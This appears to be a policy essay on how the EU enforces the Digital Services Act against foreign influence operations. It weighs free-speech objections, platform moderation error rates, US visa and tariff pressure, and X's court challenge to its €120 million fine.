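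The Commission also planned a European Centre for Democratic Resilience, where EU institutions and member states that choose to join would share expertise and warnings. Such a centre could tell Lithuania that a network now posting in Lithuanian had used the same servers in France a month earlier. Lithuania would still have to persuade the platform to act. A government that considers Russian interference harmless or useful could also decline to join.

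The DSA incidents and crisis protocol was also only a plan when the Commission presented the Shield, whereas the crisis mechanism in Article 36 already existed. Pingen reports that the Commission was still preparing the protocol with the national coordinators' board later that month. The protocol's value will depend on practical details, such as how quickly authorities must answer an alert.

The European Parliament set up a special committee on the Shield, and by the deadline of 11 February 2026 its members had proposed 1,655 amendments to the committee's draft report, according to EU DisinfoLab. The report can put pressure on the Commission but cannot bind it. Funding may matter more. Parliament is also working on AgoraEU, a proposed funding programme in the EU's next long-term budget, and EU DisinfoLab is pressing for stable support for independent monitoring. It has an obvious interest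 in the outcome, but groups like it first exposed many of the networks that authorities later acted against, including Doppelganger.

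## Do free speech and American pressure limit what the EU can do?

Free speech law limits what the EU can ask of platforms, but it protects lawful posts much more than fake accounts. American pressure has probably delayed at least one decision. It has not stopped the Commission from fining American companies, although only one of the three DSA fines so far went to an American platform.

### The free speech objection

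The DSA requires very large platforms to reduce negative effects on "civic discourse" but does not define the term. Officials might disagree about whether a viral video opposing military aid to Ukraine harms civic discourse or is part of it. Under European human rights law, people must be able to foresee which speech the state restricts, and the loose wording makes that difficult. Joan Barata, a free speech lawyer, warned in 2021, when the DSA was still a draft, that its risk duties could lead platforms to restrict lawful speech.

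The penalties make platforms more likely to delete lawful posts. A platform that does too little risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, while deleting a lawful post costs it almost nothing, because the author rarely sues. If its lawyers are unsure whether 1,000 posts add to a systemic risk, deleting them all is the cheapest option. No official has to order the deletions, so there may be no order to challenge in court.

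The Commission is a political body that proposes laws, negotiates trade deals and takes sides on the war in Ukraine. It also investigates platforms, rules on its own accusations against them and decides whether to fine them, though a court can review its decisions.

Civil liberties groups with very different politics have raised similar concerns. After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, Thierry Breton, then the commissioner in charge of the DSA, sent public warnings to several platforms. About 30 groups, including Access Now and ARTICLE 19, replied that he had treated disinformation as if it were illegal content and demanded deadlines that the Act does not contain. In August 2024 he wrote to Elon Musk, X's owner, hours before Musk interviewed Donald Trump on the platform, and warned him about amplifying harmful content. The Commission said that its president had not approved the letter,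 and Breton resigned the next month, but a company can hardly ignore a letter from the commissioner in charge of its case, even an unapproved one.

### How defenders of the Act reply

Defenders of the Digital Services Act answer that it regulates how platforms work, not what people say. According to Pingen, the board of national coordinators emphasises that systemic risks concern platforms' design, functioning and large-scale effects, not individual pieces of content. The fine on X fits this description because it concerned a misleading badge, an advertising archive and researchers' access to data.

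Martin Husovec, a law professor at the London School of Economics, argued in the *Journal of Media Law* in 2024 that the Commission cannot use the Digital Services Act to make platforms ban lawful speech, because only legislators can decide what is illegal. It can still ask for measures that do not depend on a post's message, such as limits on bulk registration. His reading of the law is convincing, but it restrains the Commission only if officials follow it or a court enforces it.

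The Act also treats harm to freedom of expression as a systemic risk. A platform that deletes lawful posts on a large scale may therefore breach the same articles as one that ignores bots. The Commission has never fined a platform for deleting too many posts, but its case over Meta's complaints system protected users whose posts Meta had removed. CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* (2026) quotes the EU's technology chief as saying people no longer need up to 20 clicks to report illegal content or protect their freedom of expression.

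The Act gives users rights against platforms. A platform that removes or demotes a post must normally tell the author why. The author then has at least six months to complain, and the platform may not decide the complaint by software alone. An author who is still dissatisfied can go to a certified dispute body, whose decisions do not bind the platform, or to a court. In July 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled that X had broken the Act by hiding the account of Danny Mekić, a researcher who had criticised a Commission proposal, without properly explaining why. Alaphilippe gives another Dutch example, in which the digital rights group Bits of Freedom won Instagram users the feed without profiling that the Act promises.

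Companies can challenge the Commission at the EU's General Court and then appeal to the Court of Justice. In September 2025, for example, the General Court ruled for Meta and TikTok in a dispute over how the Commission calculated platforms' supervision fees. But the right to sue mainly helps companies that want to use it. If a platform quietly tightens its rules after a meeting in Brussels, a court has no decision to review, and users may never learn why their posts reach fewer people.

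### When real citizens spread a foreign claim

Suppose 2,000 real people in Germany belong to a chat group that opposes military aid to Ukraine. A Russian state agency falsely reports that the German government plans to ration electricity to supply Ukrainian arms factories. The group's organiser asks everyone to post the claim at 7 pm in their own words. Nobody receives money or uses a false name, and most members believe the story.

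An official could, as critics fear, describe these people as proxies of a foreign state and their posts as foreign manipulation. But the DSA refers more narrowly to "inauthentic use" and "automated exploitation", and these 2,000 people are neither fake nor automated. The Act does not require platforms to delete their posts, and these users would have good grounds for appeal if a platform did.

The platform could still stop its recommender system from treating 2,000 simultaneous posts as 2,000 independent signs of popularity. This would be content-neutral if the platform did the same when a trade union or climate group organised the same kind of action. Critics could fairly reply that even a neutral rule would make it harder for people without money to get noticed, because they rely on organising.

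The Commission's non-binding 2024 election guidelines advise platforms to give less prominence to content that fact-checkers have found false. The argument about conduct and design is much weaker here, because the platform would be reducing the reach of a sincere political post based on what it claims.

If 150 of the 2,000 accounts turned out to be fake, the platform could delete them and leave the other 1,850 alone. If Russia were secretly paying the organiser, the platform could act against the organiser's account or publish what it knew about the payment, but the members would still be expressing their own opinions. The EU is therefore fairly free to pursue whatever an operation conceals, but free speech gives it much less room to act once citizens have adopted the operation's message.

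### Do platforms remove too much?

Platforms make many mistakes. The Commission reported in February 2026 that users had challenged about 165 million moderation decisions in two years through platforms' own complaints systems, and that platforms had reversed nearly 50 million of them, or about 30%. In the first half of 2025, dispute bodies handled more than 1,800 cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they closed.

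Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, reported an even higher rate in its first year, overturning more than three-quarters of over 1,500 decisions. However, that figure includes cases it decided for the user by default because the platform did not send the disputed content. These default decisions are good evidence that platforms cooperated poorly, but not that they wrongly deleted content.

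Reversal rates don't measure how often platforms are wrong overall. Suppose a platform removes 10 million posts, users appeal 500,000 of the removals, and the platform restores 150,000 posts. It has reversed 30% of the appealed removals but 1.5% of all removals. The 9.5 million removals that users did not appeal might include 50,000 mistakes or two million, because some users with a good case never appeal and others appeal whenever they can.

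In January 2025, Meta's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, wrote that one or two in ten of the company's removals worldwide might have been mistakes. He was announcing looser rules at the time, so he had a reason to stress past errors.

The Future of Free Speech, a research centre at Vanderbilt University, collected comments that had disappeared from large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in France, Germany and Sweden, and had lawyers assess whether they were legal. Depending on the country and platform, between 87.5% and 99.7% were. But outsiders cannot tell whether the platform, the page or channel owner, or the commenter deleted a comment. Spam and insults are also usually legal, and most users are glad to have them removed.

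None of these figures isolates the effect of the DSA. The centre collected its comments in 2023, before the Act applied to most platforms. Appeals may also have increased because the Act made appealing easier, which would raise the reversal total even though users' rights had improved. The figures do not separate posts about elections from nudity or counterfeit handbags, and they leave out posts that people decided not to write. Neither side therefore has evidence of how many lawful political posts platforms would have left online without the Act.

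### The House reports

American opposition grew quickly after Trump returned to office in January 2025. In a speech in Munich that February, Vice President JD Vance cited Romania's annulled vote as a sign that Europe was retreating from free speech.

The House Judiciary Committee, which had subpoenaed documents from technology companies, published its first report on the DSA in July 2025. The report described a Commission workshop two months earlier at which platforms discussed invented cases. In one case, the phrase "we need to take back our country" accompanied a meme that called a woman in a hijab a terrorist, and the exercise listed the phrase as illegal hate speech. That label would be alarming if it applied to the phrase alone.

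Another example is harder to defend. The Polish institute NASK had flagged a TikTok post arguing that electric cars were neither ecological nor economical. That is an ordinary political opinion, and a state body had no good reason to flag it.

The Commission called the accusation of censorship unfounded. It said that platforms had made more than 99% of their moderation decisions on their own initiative under their own terms, and that orders from authorities accounted for less than 0.001% of removals. These figures show that direct orders are rare, but they do not address the committee's main claim that the Commission influenced the platforms' terms.

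A second report, in February 2026, tried to document that influence with emails and records of meetings. Alliance Defending Freedom's *X v. The European Commission* cites the committee as finding that American companies met EU commissioners more than 90 times between 2022 and 2024 to adopt restrictive guidelines. The number of meetings proves little, since a regulator has to talk to the companies it supervises. The documents are more useful, because some show officials asking about platforms' worldwide rules, which also affect Americans. But the committee's majority chose which documents to publish and had already made up its mind about the Act. Clear proof of coercion would be a message from an official threatening to fine a platform unless it removed particular lawful posts.

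According to the second report, TikTok also told the Commission that it had found no network of 25,000 accounts associated with Călin Georgescu's campaign in Romania. This weakens the claim that his campaign ran such a network. It does not contradict TikTok's own report that about 27,000 fake accounts promoted him, since somebody else may have paid for them.

### Visas and tariffs

In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreigners who "censor" Americans. On 23 December, 18 days after the fine on X, the State Department applied them to five Europeans: Breton, Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and the two heads of HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse. The Commission condemned the bans, asked for an explanation and said it was ready to respond quickly to defend its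 right to make rules. A US judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining Ahmed, who lives in the United States.

The bans may do more damage to outside monitoring than to the Commission. A commissioner can do the job without visiting Washington, but a small research group may depend on American donors, conferences or staff. Four of the five people on the list worked for such groups, which supply some of the evidence regulators use. Alaphilippe recalls that in February 2026 the Commission told civil society groups not to let themselves be scared, and he suggests the groups tell the Commission the same.

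The United States has used trade threats to press the EU to change its digital rules. In February 2025 Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign digital rules. In November Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower steel tariffs to changes in the EU's rules. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, called this blackmail. The Commission has consistently said that its digital laws are not part of trade negotiations.

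The dispute escalated again in July 2026, when 25 members of Congress asked for trade investigations (Foo, 2026, *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*). Their request covered both the DSA and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). Two days later the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. The next day Trump announced an investigation, predicted a "substantial" tariff and said the penalties would be "entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). The investigation would be under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs against countries whose trade practices the US finds unreasonable or discriminatory.

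### X's challenge in court

X's operating company, its parent X Holdings, their affiliate X.AI Holdings, and Musk brought three cases against the fine on 16 February 2026. EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026) sets out X.AI Holdings' eight arguments. The table groups them and adds the likely result if the court accepts each one.

| Argument | Likely result if the court agrees |
| --- | --- |
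| The Commission never validly designated X.AI Holdings or notified it of that decision | X.AI Holdings escapes liability, but X's operating company may not |
| Only the company that runs the service is its "provider", not its owners and affiliates | The Commission has to pursue fewer companies and may face a lower limit on fines |
| The Commission withheld evidence and full access to its file | The court annuls the decision, but the Commission can repeat the procedure |
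| The Commission interpreted the ban on deceptive design too broadly | Platforms get more freedom to sell badges like X's |
| The Commission interpreted the duties on advertising archives and data access too broadly | Journalists and researchers can demand less from every very large platform |
| The Commission miscalculated the fine and did not give adequate reasons | The court reduces or annuls the fine |

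The argument over who is the "provider" could greatly affect the maximum fine. If X had a turnover of €2.5 billion and Musk's other companies added €22.5 billion, the maximum would be €150 million based on X alone and €1.5 billion based on the whole group.

ADF International's *X challenges €120m fine under EU censorship law at top European court* (2026), a statement by a conservative Christian legal group that supports X's appeal, calls the DSA a censorship law. But X.AI Holdings argues only that the Commission's interpretation of the rule on deceptive design conflicts with the Act's own aim of promoting free speech. It does not ask the court to strike down the Act on free speech grounds. The related cases raise similar points and, according to MLex's *Details of X’s Digital Services Act appeal published in EU Official Journal* (2026), also challenge the legality of the rules governing the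 Commission's procedure.

On 24 September 2026 the US government applied to intervene in support of X and Musk. The US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) objects mainly that the Commission looked beyond X's corporate structure to Musk and to American companies unconnected with the service. That objection raises a serious legal question but has little to do with free speech.

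The court first has to decide whether the US has a sufficient interest in the result to join X's case. The first Trump administration tried and failed to join Apple's case over a €13 billion Irish tax bill, according to 杨's *美国政府支持马斯克*, a Chinese report that draws on Bloomberg. Even if admitted, the US can only support X's request, not add its own claims.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier defended the EU's "sovereign right" to legislate and said the case would not affect trade talks, according to Cook and Chan. AFP's *EU says ‘ready to defend’ X fine* (2026) quotes him as calling the case "very solid".

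A judgment is probably a long way off. The General Court took 28 months to rule on Amazon's challenge to its designation as a very large platform, and at that pace it would rule on X in June 2028. Meanwhile, X is changing its service. The European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) calls the plan an important step towards letting outsiders monitor X's systemic risks.

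X has said that its appeal could set precedents on enforcement, the calculation of penalties and fundamental rights, according to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*. That is plausible for enforcement and penalties. But the fine does not rely on Articles 34 and 35, so the court does not need to define "civic discourse" or decide how far a platform must go against an influence operation. Whoever wins, the ruling may neither weaken the duties in those articles nor show that they are compatible with free speech.

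### Has the pressure worked?

The best evidence of delay concerns X. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing officials, that the Commission had put off its decision on X while it negotiated a trade deal with Washington. The Commission denied any connection. It fined X 17 months after its preliminary findings, compared with about 13 months for AliExpress and 10 for Temu, both Chinese-owned. Three cases are too few to prove much, but the difference is consistent with a delay of several months.

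Pressure may also have affected the size of the fine. In April 2025 the *New York Times* reported that officials were considering a penalty of more than $1 billion, but the Commission eventually fined X €120 million, which it said was proportionate to the breaches. The earlier figure may have been speculative, and X could still face another fine in the open parts of the case.

The Commission's silence about X's fine may be another sign of caution. Alaphilippe reports that the Commission would not say whether X had paid or provided a guarantee, and contrasts this with how proudly it used to announce antitrust fines against Google. A regulator that wants to deter other companies would normally tell them if X had paid.

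But the Commission has also acted when it was politically inconvenient. It fined X 11 days after Lutnick's offer on steel, and opened the case about Grok a month after the visa bans. On 3 December 2026, it issued preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements while new tariffs were still a threat. The fines on Temu and AliExpress are weaker evidence of independence from American pressure, because Washington has no obvious reason to protect Chinese shops.

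American pressure is a poor explanation for the lack of a decision on manipulation. If it were the main reason, the Commission should have moved faster against TikTok, whose European service has a Chinese owner, than against X. Yet neither company has received preliminary findings on manipulation. Vance's criticism of the Romanian annulment may have made the TikTok case more sensitive too, but it did not stop the Commission from issuing five other sets of findings against TikTok. Pressure could matter more in cases the Commission never opens, but those leave no public record.
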